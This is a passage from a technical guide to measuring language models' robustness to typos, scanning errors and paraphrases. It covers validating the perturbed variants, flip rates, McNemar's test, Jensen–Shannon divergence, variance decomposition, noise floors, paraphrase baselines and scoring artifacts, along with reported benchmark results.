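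Chiang (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found that four widely used synonym substitution methods produce many substitutes that are ungrammatical or change the meaning. One reason is that the methods based on WordNet ignore which sense of a word is meant. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), human raters generally thought the substitutes did not preserve the meaning, whether or not they saw the surrounding text.

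Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a much larger study, with 378 participants and nine attack programs. Participants first labelled single texts as positive or negative. They gave the correct label to 71.9 percent of the variants, compared with 88.8 percent of the unaltered texts. Later they saw variants next to their sources and rated whether the meaning survived, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes). The average rating was only 2.11, where 2 meant "somehow".

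Variants from one program, Kuleshov, scored 86.8 percent on labels, almost as high as unaltered texts, but only 2.09 for meaning. A review can lose most of its details and still be clearly negative, so it can meet the answer standard while failing the message standard. Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that the number of altered words had no measurable effect on whether people chose the right label, so a small edit is not necessarily safe.

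Attack programs keep only the variants that fool the classifier, which favours faulty ones. *Double Perturbation* (2021) reports that people saw the same sentiment before and after a synonym swap in 85 percent of ordinary examples, but in only 71 percent of examples where a swap could change the model's output. A tester who makes random typos doesn't search for failures, but faulty variants are still more common among the changed answers, as in the example of the 60 changed answers.

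### Two recent validations

Romanou and colleagues concentrated on the four kinds of perturbation they considered most likely to damage a question: typos, deleted stop words (common words such as "of" and "to"), merged words and split words. Three expert annotators labelled 35 variants of each kind from each of six benchmarks. They first judged each variant by the answer standard. If it failed, they recorded whether the damage was to a logical word, a mathematical expression or a scientific term.

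To cover more cases, the team gave GPT-5 the same task with 100 variants for each combination of benchmark and perturbation. GPT-5 found five failures among the 2,400 variants, a pass rate of 99.8 percent. The failures involved small but essential words. Splitting "greater than" can destroy a comparison, and deleting "of" or "to" can obscure how two quantities are related.

GPT-5 accepted 99.8 percent of the variants, which is probably too many. It agreed with the human annotators on 94.0 percent of cases. Since GPT-5 rejected almost no variants, most of the other 6 percent must be ones that people rejected and GPT-5 accepted. This suggests a true failure rate closer to one in twenty than one in five hundred. The difference matters because word-level changes lowered the tested models' scores by about 6 to 9 points at worst.

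Tran's judge was Llama-3.3-70B, a different and stronger model than the one that writes perturber's paraphrases. It decided three times whether the texts in each of 313 pairs meant the same. It accepted all the formatting changes and 74% of the word-level changes. To check that the judge wasn't approving everything, Tran included perturbations that deliberately change the content, such as adding hidden instructions. The judge accepted only 15% of those.

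The judge made some odd decisions. In one pair, it accepted a change from a question beginning "What is the capital of France" to one beginning "Why did the capital of France". All the pairs came from six source texts, so the rates are weak evidence of how each perturbation would perform on other material. Tran presents the rates as a demonstration that the method works.

A judge's pass rate can be high because the texts have hardly changed, so Tran also measured how much each text had changed, using edit distance scaled for length. The median was 0.13 for character-level changes and up to 0.52 for rewrites by a language model.

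Tran considered using embedding similarity for this purpose. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. But embedding similarity therefore measures meaning, which the judge already assesses. Its rank correlation with the judge's verdicts was 0.57, while that of edit distance was −0.37, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Tran calls edit distance nearly independent of the judge. A correlation of −0.37 is too strong for that description, but edit distance does measure something different.

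Romanou and colleagues used embeddings as extra support and reported an average similarity of 0.962 between sources and variants. That number is hard to interpret without human ratings to show at what similarity variants start to lose the original meaning. Morris and colleagues used human ratings to set such a threshold for a different embedding model and arrived at 0.98. Like edit distance, embeddings may miss the change from 1907 to 1901.

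The gap between 99.8 percent and 0.74 can't be put down to the two standards alone, because the judges, texts and perturbations also differed. Tran's word-level family, for example, includes swaps such as "off" for "of". Studies that applied both standards to the same kinds of variant are better evidence. Dyrmishi and colleagues did this, and *EST-PRM* (2026) did it for worked solutions to mathematical problems. In *EST-PRM*, one kind of change preserved the final answer in 99.2 percent of cases and the reasoning in 96.4 percent.

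### Typos that destroy the task

Light typos mostly leave the meaning intact, but heavy ones do not. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 45 prompts from six benchmarks and used MulTypo to make a variant of each at three typo rates. Two members of the team rated every variant, and a third settled disagreements. A variant passed only if it kept the overall meaning and the key information needed for the task.

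| Typos per word | Variants that passed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88.3 percent |
| 0.4 | 76.7 percent |
| 0.7 | 63.3 percent |

At the highest typo rate, more than a third of the variants had lost something the task needed, so Liu and colleagues don't attribute all of the drop in model scores to the spelling. They also tested rewrites that imitate the grammar and word choice of people learning English. Only 60.0 to 73.3 percent of these passed, depending on the first language imitated. This was fewer than with light typos, even though the rewriting tool was designed to keep the meaning.

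These figures make GPT-5's near-perfect pass rate for Brittlebench look even more doubtful, since Brittlebench's default typos are heavy. Liu and colleagues' stricter standard explains some of the difference. Another possible reason is that a strong language model can reconstruct text that people find unreadable and then accepts it as intact.

### Paraphrases that make the passage easier

A paraphrase can pass both standards and still spoil the comparison by being easier to understand than its source. Suppose the source passage reads: "Carts, which had had the use of the bridge at Harlow since it opened in May 1907, lost it in 1931." A model might rewrite this as: "The bridge at Harlow opened in May 1907. It closed to carts in 1931." The facts are the same, but the opening date is easier to find. If the new wording makes the tested model get some questions wrong but the simpler sentences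 help it answer others, the tester may see no change in the score and miss both fragility and memorisation.

Romanou and colleagues suspected their own paraphrases of this because the paraphrases did little harm to most models and raised the accuracy of the smallest Llama model by up to 3.2 points. But the models may simply cope well with new wording, and the scores alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

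But model-written paraphrases are not always easier. Navarro Carranza found that both models he tested scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower on school science questions after paraphrasing. The effect seems to depend on the questions, the paraphrasing model and its instructions, so each new set of paraphrases needs its own check.

Rewriting can also make a question harder or change what it asks. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that combines six kinds of change. The method turned "At what age can you vote?" into a long question about voting in the United States, so the original answer was no longer correct.

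To detect such shifts, Sun and colleagues use models that showed no sign of having seen the benchmark. They run each model on both versions and calculate fidelity, the share of questions it gets right both times or wrong both times. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fidelity was 0.935 for synonyms and 0.927 for typos, but only 0.686 for the method with six changes. Variants with low fidelity need a closer look, but they aren't necessarily bad, because the model may simply be sensitive to wording.

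*The Wording Effect* (2026) first checks that every variant keeps the same correct answer, then counts the model's answers that change from wrong to right separately from those that change from right to wrong. If wrong-to-right changes clearly outnumber right-to-wrong changes on questions the model has never seen, the paraphrases have probably made the questions easier.

### Judges that share the paraphraser's habits

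Using the same model to write and judge paraphrases is risky because it can miss its own errors. If it treats "carts" and "wagons" as interchangeable when writing, it will probably do so again when judging. GPT-4o did both for Brittlebench, but Romanou and colleagues reduced the risk by also having three people rate paraphrases from 1 to 5. About 98 percent of the human ratings were 4 or 5, and GPT-4o matched the rounded human average in 83.3 percent of cases.

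That is reassuring about the paraphrases, but it is weaker evidence that the judge is reliable. When nearly all the ratings are high, a judge can agree with people most of the time even if it often misses the rare failures. It is better to use a different model as the judge, as in Tran's study, though two models trained on similar text may still miss some of the same errors.

### A checking procedure

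The tester first decides which standard the experiment needs and how many variants people will check. To estimate a pass rate to within a margin e, with 95 percent confidence, the usual formula for a large collection is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

p is the expected pass rate, and 0.5 is the cautious choice because it gives the largest sample. A margin of 5 percentage points requires 385 variants. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) gives 381 for a collection of 38,692, after a small correction for the collection's finite size. But those variants came from 34 perturbation methods, so the sample has only about eleven per method. The sample can give a good overall pass rate and still miss one method that fails badly.

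It is therefore better to set a minimum number of variants to check for each kind of perturbation. *SAGE* (2026) used 50 for each of seven kinds. If all 50 pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, because the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is roughly 3/n when none of n variants fail. With 100 variants the limit is about 3 percent, which is still too loose if the tester expects an effect of 2 percentage points.

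At least two people should label each variant, with a third to settle disagreements. None of them should know which perturbation produced it or how the model answered. The annotators in *EST-PRM* saw neither the type of change nor the scores. It helps to show the variant alone first and ask the test question, because someone who has just read "1907" in the source may not notice that the date is unreadable in the variant. The annotator can then see both texts and say whether the meaning is the same. For multiple-choice questions, *SAGE* adds a useful check that there is still only one correct option.

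The sample should also contain controls. Unaltered passages show how often people answer wrongly even when the text hasn't been changed, which was 11 percent of the time in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study. Deliberately faulty variants, such as the Harlow sentence with 1901, show whether annotators are paying attention. Romanou and colleagues included about 5 percent poor paraphrases for a similar purpose. If a language model does most of the judging, it should get the same controls, and the tester should report how many faulty variants it caught.

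After the model has run, the annotators should check every pair on which its answer changed, mixed with a random sample of the other pairs so that they can't tell which is which. When they reject a variant, the tester also removes its source passage from the comparison so that both scores cover the same questions.

Finally, the tester reports the result with and without the rejected variants. Suppose a model answers 450 of 500 questions correctly from the source passages and 410 from the variants, a drop of 8 points. The annotators check all 500 pairs and reject 30 variants. The model had answered all 30 of those questions correctly from the source, but only 5 from the variant. Without those pairs, it scores 420 out of 470 on the sources and 405 on the variants, a drop of 3.2 points. Readers need both figures because the smaller one is the better estimate of how the wording affects the model,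 but it leaves out the most heavily damaged passages.

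## Running the comparison and measuring the change

The tester gives the model every source passage and every checked variant, each in a fresh conversation, because a model that has just read the clean Harlow sentence could reuse its answer on the damaged one. Running sources and variants in mixed order also helps, because companies sometimes update the model behind a name. If all the variants run a week after all the sources, an update in between can look like an effect of the typos. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, recorded which model answered each call and stopped the experiment if it changed.

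The tester should keep the raw answers as well as the scores. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested eight models through a commercial service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. Nobody can run that study again, but others can still reanalyse the saved outputs.

### Counting the changes

Suppose there are 500 passages, each with one question and one variant. The model answers 400 questions correctly from the source passages. On the variants, it gets 40 of those 400 wrong and answers 25 of the other 100 correctly.

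| | Right on variant | Wrong on variant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on source | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Wrong on source | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Total | 385 | 115 | 500 |

Accuracy falls from 80 to 77 percent. With b broken answers, r repaired answers and N items, the net accuracy change is

$$\Delta = \frac{r - b}{N} = \frac{25 - 40}{500} = -0.03$$

The flip rate is the share of items on which the answer changes. If the model answers y to the source and y′ to the variant, then

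$$FR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_i \neq y_i']$$

where the bracket counts as 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they match. Correctness flips on 65 items here, or 13 percent. The flip rate itself may be higher, because a model can replace one wrong answer with another. If 10 of the 75 answers that stay wrong also change, for example from 1931 to 1913, the flip rate is 75/500, or 15 percent. On yes/no questions the two figures are always equal.

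Net accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many individual answers change between right and wrong. If the model had gone from right to wrong on 40 items and from wrong to right on another 40, its accuracy would not have changed, although correctness flipped on 16 percent of the items. Net accuracy change is the right figure for someone who only wants to know how many more mistakes to expect from messy input, but the flip rate is a better measure of consistency.

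Papers define a flip differently. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), a study of school mathematics problems with changed names and number formats, counts only answers that change from right to wrong. In the example, that would be 40 of 500, or 8 percent. Other studies divide by the number of items the model got right at first, which gives 40 of 400, or 10 percent. Readers need to see the formula because the same experiment can produce a reported figure of 3, 8, 10, 13 or 15 percent.

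Some studies also search for failures. Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, let one model rewrite a problem up to 15 times, until the tested model gave a wrong answer. Llama 3 8B failed on 64 percent of the problems it had originally solved. That sounds catastrophic, but a model that failed on any given rewrite with a probability of only 7 percent would fail at least once in 15 independent tries with probability

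$$1 - 0.93^{15} \approx 0.66$$

The rewriting model learned from each attempt, so the rewrites were not independent and this calculation does not recover the true average. It does show why a figure from a search, which is good for finding weaknesses, should not be compared with an ordinary flip rate, which is good for estimating how common they are.

If the variants differ in how heavily they alter the text, one overall flip rate mixes light and heavy damage. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) defines a separate flip rate for each strength s:

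$$FR(s) = \frac{\text{number of items of strength } s \text{ whose answer changes}}{\text{number of items of strength } s}$$

For typos, the tester could measure strength as the character error rate of the finished variant. The tester can then plot the flip rate against that error rate, with the unchanged text at zero.

### Could the drop be chance?

A drop of 3 points on 500 items may be luck. McNemar's test uses only the items whose correctness changed. If the new wording were as likely to repair an answer as to break one, the 65 changes should split roughly evenly, like 65 tosses of a coin. The test statistic measures how far the split is from even:

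$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - r)^2}{b + r} = \frac{(40 - 25)^2}{40 + 25} = \frac{225}{65} = 3.46$$

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, meaning a split at least this uneven would occur by chance in about 6 percent of such experiments. The result narrowly misses the usual cut-off of 5 percent, which corresponds to a statistic of 3.84.

The test only checks whether the changes go more in one direction than the other, so p above 0.05 does not show that the model is robust. Correctness flipped on 65 items, and whether that is a lot depends on how many flip when the tester repeats the same input.

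McNemar's test is a paired test, because it compares two answers to the same item. Treating the scores as coming from two separate groups of 500 items gives a standard error of 2.6 percentage points on the difference. Pairing reduces this to 1.6 points and gives a 95 percent interval of −6.1 to +0.1 points for the net change. Item difficulty affects both scores alike, so most of its effect cancels when the tester subtracts item by item.

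*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how large a gap between two models must be to reach p < 0.05 on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half the problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a gap of 11 points, and pairing lowers this to 8. If the tester also has each model answer every problem many times and averages the results, a gap of 2 to 4 points is enough. Wang compares different models, but the method suits a comparison of one model's answers to two wordings even better, since those answers usually agree more.

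Averaging reduces two kinds of noise in a score. Prediction noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, and collecting more answers per question reduces it. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, so only adding more questions reduces it. A tester who cares only about these 500 passages can ignore data noise, but most testers want to know how the model handles this kind of text in general.

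If a tester makes five variants of each of 500 passages, the 2,500 variants are not independent items, because a confusing passage will probably affect the results on all five of its variants. A bootstrap that resamples whole passages accounts for this well. A program draws 500 passages at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and includes all the variants of each passage it draws. It calculates the flip rate, then repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95 percent of the results form an interval for the flip rate.

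The same method shows how far to trust a ranking of models. Sarkar ranked eight models by how similar their outputs were when he repeated a request. With at most 22 prompts per model, he could identify the worst model but not the best. When he resampled the prompts, the model in last place stayed there in 99 percent of the draws, while the top two each kept their place in 68 percent and the middle four in only 27 to 48 percent.

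### Measuring changes in probability

The flip rate registers a change only when the model's chosen answer changes. Many models also make available the probability they give each answer, and the probabilities can move a long way without changing the choice. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It builds on the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which for distributions P and Q over the possible answers k is

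$$KL(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}$$

KL depends on which distribution comes first, and it has no upper limit. The JSD avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, M:

$$JSD(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}KL(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}KL(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Here are two passages with only two possible answers, 1907 and 1931:

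| Probability of 1907 on source | Probability of 1907 on variant | Does the answer flip? | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | No | 0.021 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes | 0.007 |

The probability moves by 0.10 in both rows. The JSD is about three times as large in the first row, because the model went from nearly certain to noticeably less certain, but only the second row adds to the flip rate. The flip rate will be high for an undecided model even after trivial changes, and it can stay at zero while a confident model loses much of its confidence.

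Comparing items one by one with JSD can therefore detect effects that flip rates miss. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a simulation in *Compared to What?*. They took a model's real probabilities for 100 medical cases, added random shifts to imitate ordinary rewording, and added extra shifts to imitate a real effect. For moderate effects in some conditions, tests based on JSD found the difference nearly every time, while tests based on flip rate found it little more often than their false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The simulation somewhat disadvantages the flip rate because it drew each yes or no at random from the probabilities, which adds noise that a model set to give its most probable answer would not have. Even without that noise, the flip rate would lose information by reducing each probability to a yes or no.

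JSD does not show whether the answers got better or worse, so the tester also needs to measure accuracy. With enough items, JSD can detect shifts too small to matter to users. It also requires the model's output probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models, and the probability of the first token means little for a long written answer.

If the probabilities are unavailable, the tester can estimate them by asking the same question, say, ten times for each wording and counting the answers. But two batches of ten will usually differ a little even when the wording is identical, so the estimated JSD is above zero with no effect at all. A permutation test corrects for this. For each item, a program pools the 20 answers, deals them at random into two new batches of ten, and recalculates the average JSD over all items. It repeats this thousands of times. If the real average is higher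 than nearly all the shuffled ones, the wording made a difference. (Memorisation tests usually compare the loss on the text itself, which needs different controls.)

### Splitting the variance

With several variants per item, the tester can also ask how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording and how much from some items being harder than others. Romanou and colleagues answer this by splitting the variance. Let Y be 1 when an answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, let D stand for the item and P for the perturbation. Then

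$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{item part}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{prompt part}}$$

The item part is the variance of the items' average scores. The prompt part is the variance of the scores among the variants of one item, averaged over all items. Brittleness is the prompt part divided by the total variance.

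A small example has three items with four variants each:

| Item | Variants answered correctly | Share correct | Variance within the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

Six of the twelve answers are right, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The prompt part is the average of the last column, 0.25/3 = 0.083. The item part is the variance of the shares 1, 0.5 and 0, which is 0.167. Brittleness is 0.083/0.25, or one third.

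Doubling the prompt part gives the rate of flips between randomly drawn pairs of variants. If someone picks two variants of an item at random (possibly the same one twice), the probability that one is right and the other wrong is exactly twice the variance within that item. A prompt part of 0.083 therefore means that correctness differs in about 17 percent of such pairs.

Brittleness can mislead because it is a share of the total variance. If a model answers 99 of 100 items correctly on every variant and gets the last item right on half its variants, the prompt part is only 0.0025, but the total variance is 0.005, so brittleness is about 50 percent. That is higher than in the example above, where the wording affected one item in three. When a model gets nearly everything right, there is little variation in difficulty, and a single unsteady item can produce a high brittleness score. The tester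 should report the prompt part next to the brittleness score, especially when comparing easy and hard tests.

Romanou and colleagues add up the variance due to the prompt across all benchmarks and divide it by the sum of the total variances, so a benchmark with little variance counts for less in a model's overall score. This is better than averaging the ratios, but low variance is still a problem if the model does very well on every benchmark.

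The split also assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same input. Suppose the model gets item B right half the time whatever the wording. Two of its four variants could easily come out right by luck, and the formula would assign all of that luck to the prompt part. A third term separates it, with R standing for the individual run:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_{P,R}[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(\mathbb{E}_R[Y \mid D,P])\big] + \mathbb{E}_{D,P}\big[\mathrm{Var}_R(Y \mid D,P)\big]$$

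The three terms are the item part, the true prompt part and the variation between identical runs. Estimating the last requires running each variant more than once. Romanou and colleagues ran each variant only once, so they describe their prompt part as an upper bound on the effect of the wording.

### The noise floor

The noise floor is how much the results change when the tester reruns identical input. In the example with 500 passages, correctness flipped on 13 percent of items. If two runs of the source passages disagree on 2 percent, the wording clearly had an effect, but if they disagree on 12 percent, most of the apparent effect would have occurred without any variants.

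Many testers try to remove this noise by setting the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at 0 the model always takes the most probable one. Identical inputs can still give different outputs because computers round the results of arithmetic. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order can depend on which other requests the graphics processor (GPU) is handling.

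Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the effect by running the same questions 50 times alongside changing sets of other questions. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly moved, but those between about 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, and the shifts grew as the GPU processed more requests at once. The pattern was much the same for every model and GPU they tried. It follows from how a model computes probabilities. It first gives each token a score, then converts the scores, and a small change in the score z of a token with probability p changes that probability by

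$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\Delta z$$

The factor p(1−p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can therefore change which one is more probable, and the rest of the answer continues from the new token. The items that flip on a rerun are likely to be those with near-ties, which are also the easiest for a new wording to flip, so it is risky to attribute any single flip to the wording.

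Chen and colleagues measured how often three models' results changed when the request stayed the same, using 150 tasks that required calling a software function with the right arguments. Over ten runs at temperature 0, correctness changed at least once on 0.7, 2.0 and 2.7 percent of the tasks. These figures are not comparable with an ordinary flip rate, which is based on two runs, because ten runs give more chances for a change. The researchers also tested four harmless changes to the request, such as removing extra spaces or adding a general instruction to use the tools. Accuracy barely changed, staying between 80 and 82 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the set of tasks completed correctly varied between versions.

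Squaring the standard deviations they report for individual tasks gives approximately the share of comparisons in which correctness differed, which puts reruns and rewordings on the same scale:

| Model | Two identical runs disagree | Two harmless versions disagree (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1 percent | 2.7 percent |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 percent | 1.0 percent |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2 percent | 3.5 percent |

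For the 70B model, the harmless changes did no more than rerunning. (Chen and colleagues' own headline ratios are far larger, from 11 to 58, but they divide the spread of individual tasks by the spread of whole scores, which is much smaller for any model.)

The floor also depends on the task. Sarkar asked models to list the rules and conditions in a prompt, repeated the identical request, and compared the lists using the same Jaccard similarity that Lee and colleagues applied to five-word sequences. The average similarity ranged from 0.39 to 0.96 depending on the model. A long list can differ in many more places than a date can. The tester therefore has to measure the floor on the actual task, with caching turned off, because a service that returns a stored answer will make the floor look like zero.

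Two runs give only a rough estimate of how often items change. If 10 of 500 items change, the observed rate is 2 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 1 and 3.7 percent. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compares ways of choosing a model for each question. One method beat the best single model by 5.78 percent of the items, just above a noise floor of 5.37 percent that came from only two runs. A slightly higher floor would have reversed the conclusion. The floor was also an average over models that varied widely, and a change in settings between the two runs had raised it.

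### The paraphrase baseline

Almost any edit to the input can change some answers, and rerunning the unedited input doesn't measure this effect. To attribute changes to a particular kind of edit, a tester also needs a paraphrase baseline, which measures how answers change after a harmless rewording of the same size.

Yang and colleagues developed this comparison for tests of bias. They took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, leaving out any in which the patient's gender mattered. Swapping the gender throughout each question changed 14.9 percent of the answers from a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Rewording one sentence in each question changed 14.1 percent. The difference is about 7 questions out of 919, with a p-value of 0.27, so the 14.9 percent is not strong evidence that the model treats men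 and women differently.

The larger model in the same experiment, with 70 billion parameters, gave a different result. Changing the gender altered 7.4 percent of its answers and rewording altered 6.0 percent, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.038). Only the larger model showed evidence of responding specifically to gender, although its raw flip rates were lower and would have suggested the reverse.

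The amount of rewording affects the flip rate. When Yang and colleagues had a model change 5 percent of the tokens in a set of medical cases, the flip rate on whether the patient could manage at home was 6 percent. With 60 percent of the tokens changed, it was 14 percent. Comparing a one-word edit with a large rewrite would therefore understate the edit's effect, and comparing a heavy edit with a tiny rewording would overstate it.

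To match the sizes of the two changes, they first count the token edits between the original and the edited text and divide by the number of tokens in the original. They then ask GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changes the same fraction, to within half a percentage point. A program measures each attempt and reports the result to the model, for up to 50 attempts. In one 58-token question, the gender swap changed one token, so the paraphrase also changed one, replacing "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense" in the description of an ache.

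If no attempt is close enough, they take the nearest one that doesn't exceed the target. When the target was 5 percent or less, 153 of 157 paraphrases were within the tolerance, but for large edits only 43 of 196 were. All the misses changed the text too little, which makes the baseline easier to beat. An edit that fails to beat it has therefore failed against an easy baseline, but a large edit that succeeds may have done so only because the paraphrase changed too little.

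The statistical test is paired again. For each item i, the tester calculates the JSD between the model's answers to the original and to the edited text, and subtracts the JSD between its answers to the original and to the paraphrase. With N items, an average difference of $\bar{\Delta}$ and a standard deviation of $s_\Delta$, the t statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s_\Delta / \sqrt{N}}$$

A large positive t means the edit changes the model's answers more than the paraphrase does. For flip rates, Yang and colleagues bootstrap by drawing each item together with its edited version and its paraphrase. Drawing the edited versions and paraphrases separately would lose the pairing and make the result less precise.

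The method was applied to MedPerturb, an earlier study whose results suggested that gender and writing style influence models' medical decisions. MedPerturb has 100 patient cases with three yes/no questions each. The three questions, four kinds of edit, two Llama models and five measures made 120 tests. Only 5 showed a significantly larger effect than the matched paraphrases. None of these was for gender, and all 5 were for "colorful" language (exclamations and words like "really") on the smaller model.

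Using only the noise floor from reruns would have made many more edits appear to matter. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers significantly more than rerunning did, but in only 2 of those 14 did it also change them more than the paraphrases did. Some of this gap may come from differences in how the two tests were run. The comparison with reruns used ten sampled answers for each wording, while the comparison with paraphrases used exact probabilities for two of the five measures and a majority vote of three sampled answers for the other three. Yang and colleagues don't try to separate the effect of these differences from the effect of switching the baseline from reruns to paraphrases.

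An overly strict method would also produce few significant results, so they checked that theirs could detect an obvious effect. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model's answer changed in 87 percent of cases, 84 points more than with paraphrases. In a more realistic check with 1,724 short biographies, they asked whether the person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a man's biography into a woman's shifted the probabilities towards nurse. For one model with 8 billion parameters, the flip rate was only 0.3 points above the baseline, which was not significant (p = 0.093), but the JSD was clearly significant (p = 0.00002). The model usually gave one profession such a high probability that the shift didn't change its answer.

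Gender may still have an effect even though it did not beat the baseline in MedPerturb. A small effect is easy to miss with 100 cases, and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning slightly, which would make the baseline too high.

The same method works for typos. The tester counts how many tokens the typos changed and compares the damaged text with a clean paraphrase that changes just as many. If both flip 13 percent of the answers, the model is sensitive to wording in general, and there is no evidence of a special weakness to typos. The tester has to count with the tested model's own tokenizer, since "opneed" may be several tokens where "opened" was one. A consistency test can't use this control because the paraphrase is what it tests, so it has to rely on the noise floor.

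### When the scoring causes the change

If the model answers "1907" when given the source passage and "in nineteen hundred and seven" when given the variant, a scoring program that looks for the digits will mark the second answer wrong. The tester will then count it as a broken answer, even though the model read both texts correctly.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such errors account for much of the sensitivity to wording that earlier studies reported. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, with 12 differently worded instruction templates for each set. For example, some templates labelled the answer options with letters and others with numbers. They then compared the usual automatic scoring with scoring by an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the question and decides whether the tested model's reply matches the correct answer.

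The usual method for ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, was log-likelihood scoring. A program calculates the probability the tested model assigns to each option as a continuation of the text and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, without having the model write an answer. This can go wrong when a template makes a different answer format more probable. Across the 12 templates, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of 0.28 under this method and 0.005 with the LLM judge.

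The ranking of models became more stable too. For the four models that could be scored both ways, the average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. The instability comes from crude scoring, whether or not a language model does it, so an LLM judge isn't always necessary. For mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises equivalent expressions, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's.

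For multiple-choice questions, however, the comparison changed the answer format as well as the scorer. The tested model wrote out its answer when the judge scored it, but not when the program scored it. Part of the improvement may come from letting the model answer in its own words.

Broken and repaired answers cancel in the standard deviation of accuracy, as they do in the net accuracy change. Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. Gemma-2 was either right every time or wrong every time on 86 percent of the ARC-Challenge questions, but on only 52 percent of those from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. On nearly half of the GPQA questions, then, at least one template changed whether the answer was right, though Hua and colleagues present these figures as evidence of stability. Twelve templates give more opportunities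 for a change than a single variant would.

A tester can catch most scoring errors by reading a sample of the items whose score changed, without knowing which answer came from the variant. Counting unreadable answers separately from wrong ones also helps. In Chen and colleagues' study, malformed function calls made up 30 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's failures but less than 1 percent of Gemini's. If typos raise only the number of malformed answers, the model may still understand the text but have trouble with the format, which is still a problem for programs that depend on it.

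Hua and colleagues varied the instructions but not the questions. Their result is a good reason to distrust large drops in studies that use log-likelihood scoring or rigid answer matching, including studies of typos. But it cannot show that models cope well with damaged passages, because a new instruction template leaves every fact in the question intact, while a scanning error can damage a word or date the model needs.

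## What corrupted copies show about robustness

Typos and scanning errors lower the scores of language models, including strong commercial models from late 2025. The loss varies widely by task. At the same very heavy typo rate, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 lost about 1 point on one benchmark and 25 points on another. The loss also depends on the kind of damage, the language and the model, so a single figure for "robustness to typos" means little without the details of the test.

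### Damaged exam questions

Romanou and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and six open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning before each answer. Word-level changes lowered Opus 4.5's average score across the benchmarks by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3 points.

Each of these figures is the loss from the most harmful of six word-level changes, and the most harmful change differs between models. Here are the separate results for four of the eight models, in percentage points:

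| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean questions | 78.6 | 74.0 | 78.5 | 43.5 |
| Typos | −4.3 | −9.3 | −8.5 | −9.3 |
| Common words deleted | −4.6 | −8.3 | −5.9 | −6.2 |
| Runs of extra spaces | −6.5 | −4.5 | −1.2 | −9.4 |
| Words merged | −1.9 | −3.8 | 0.0 | −2.5 |
| Words split | −1.9 | −3.6 | −0.5 | −6.3 |
| Spaces around punctuation | −0.2 | −3.7 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
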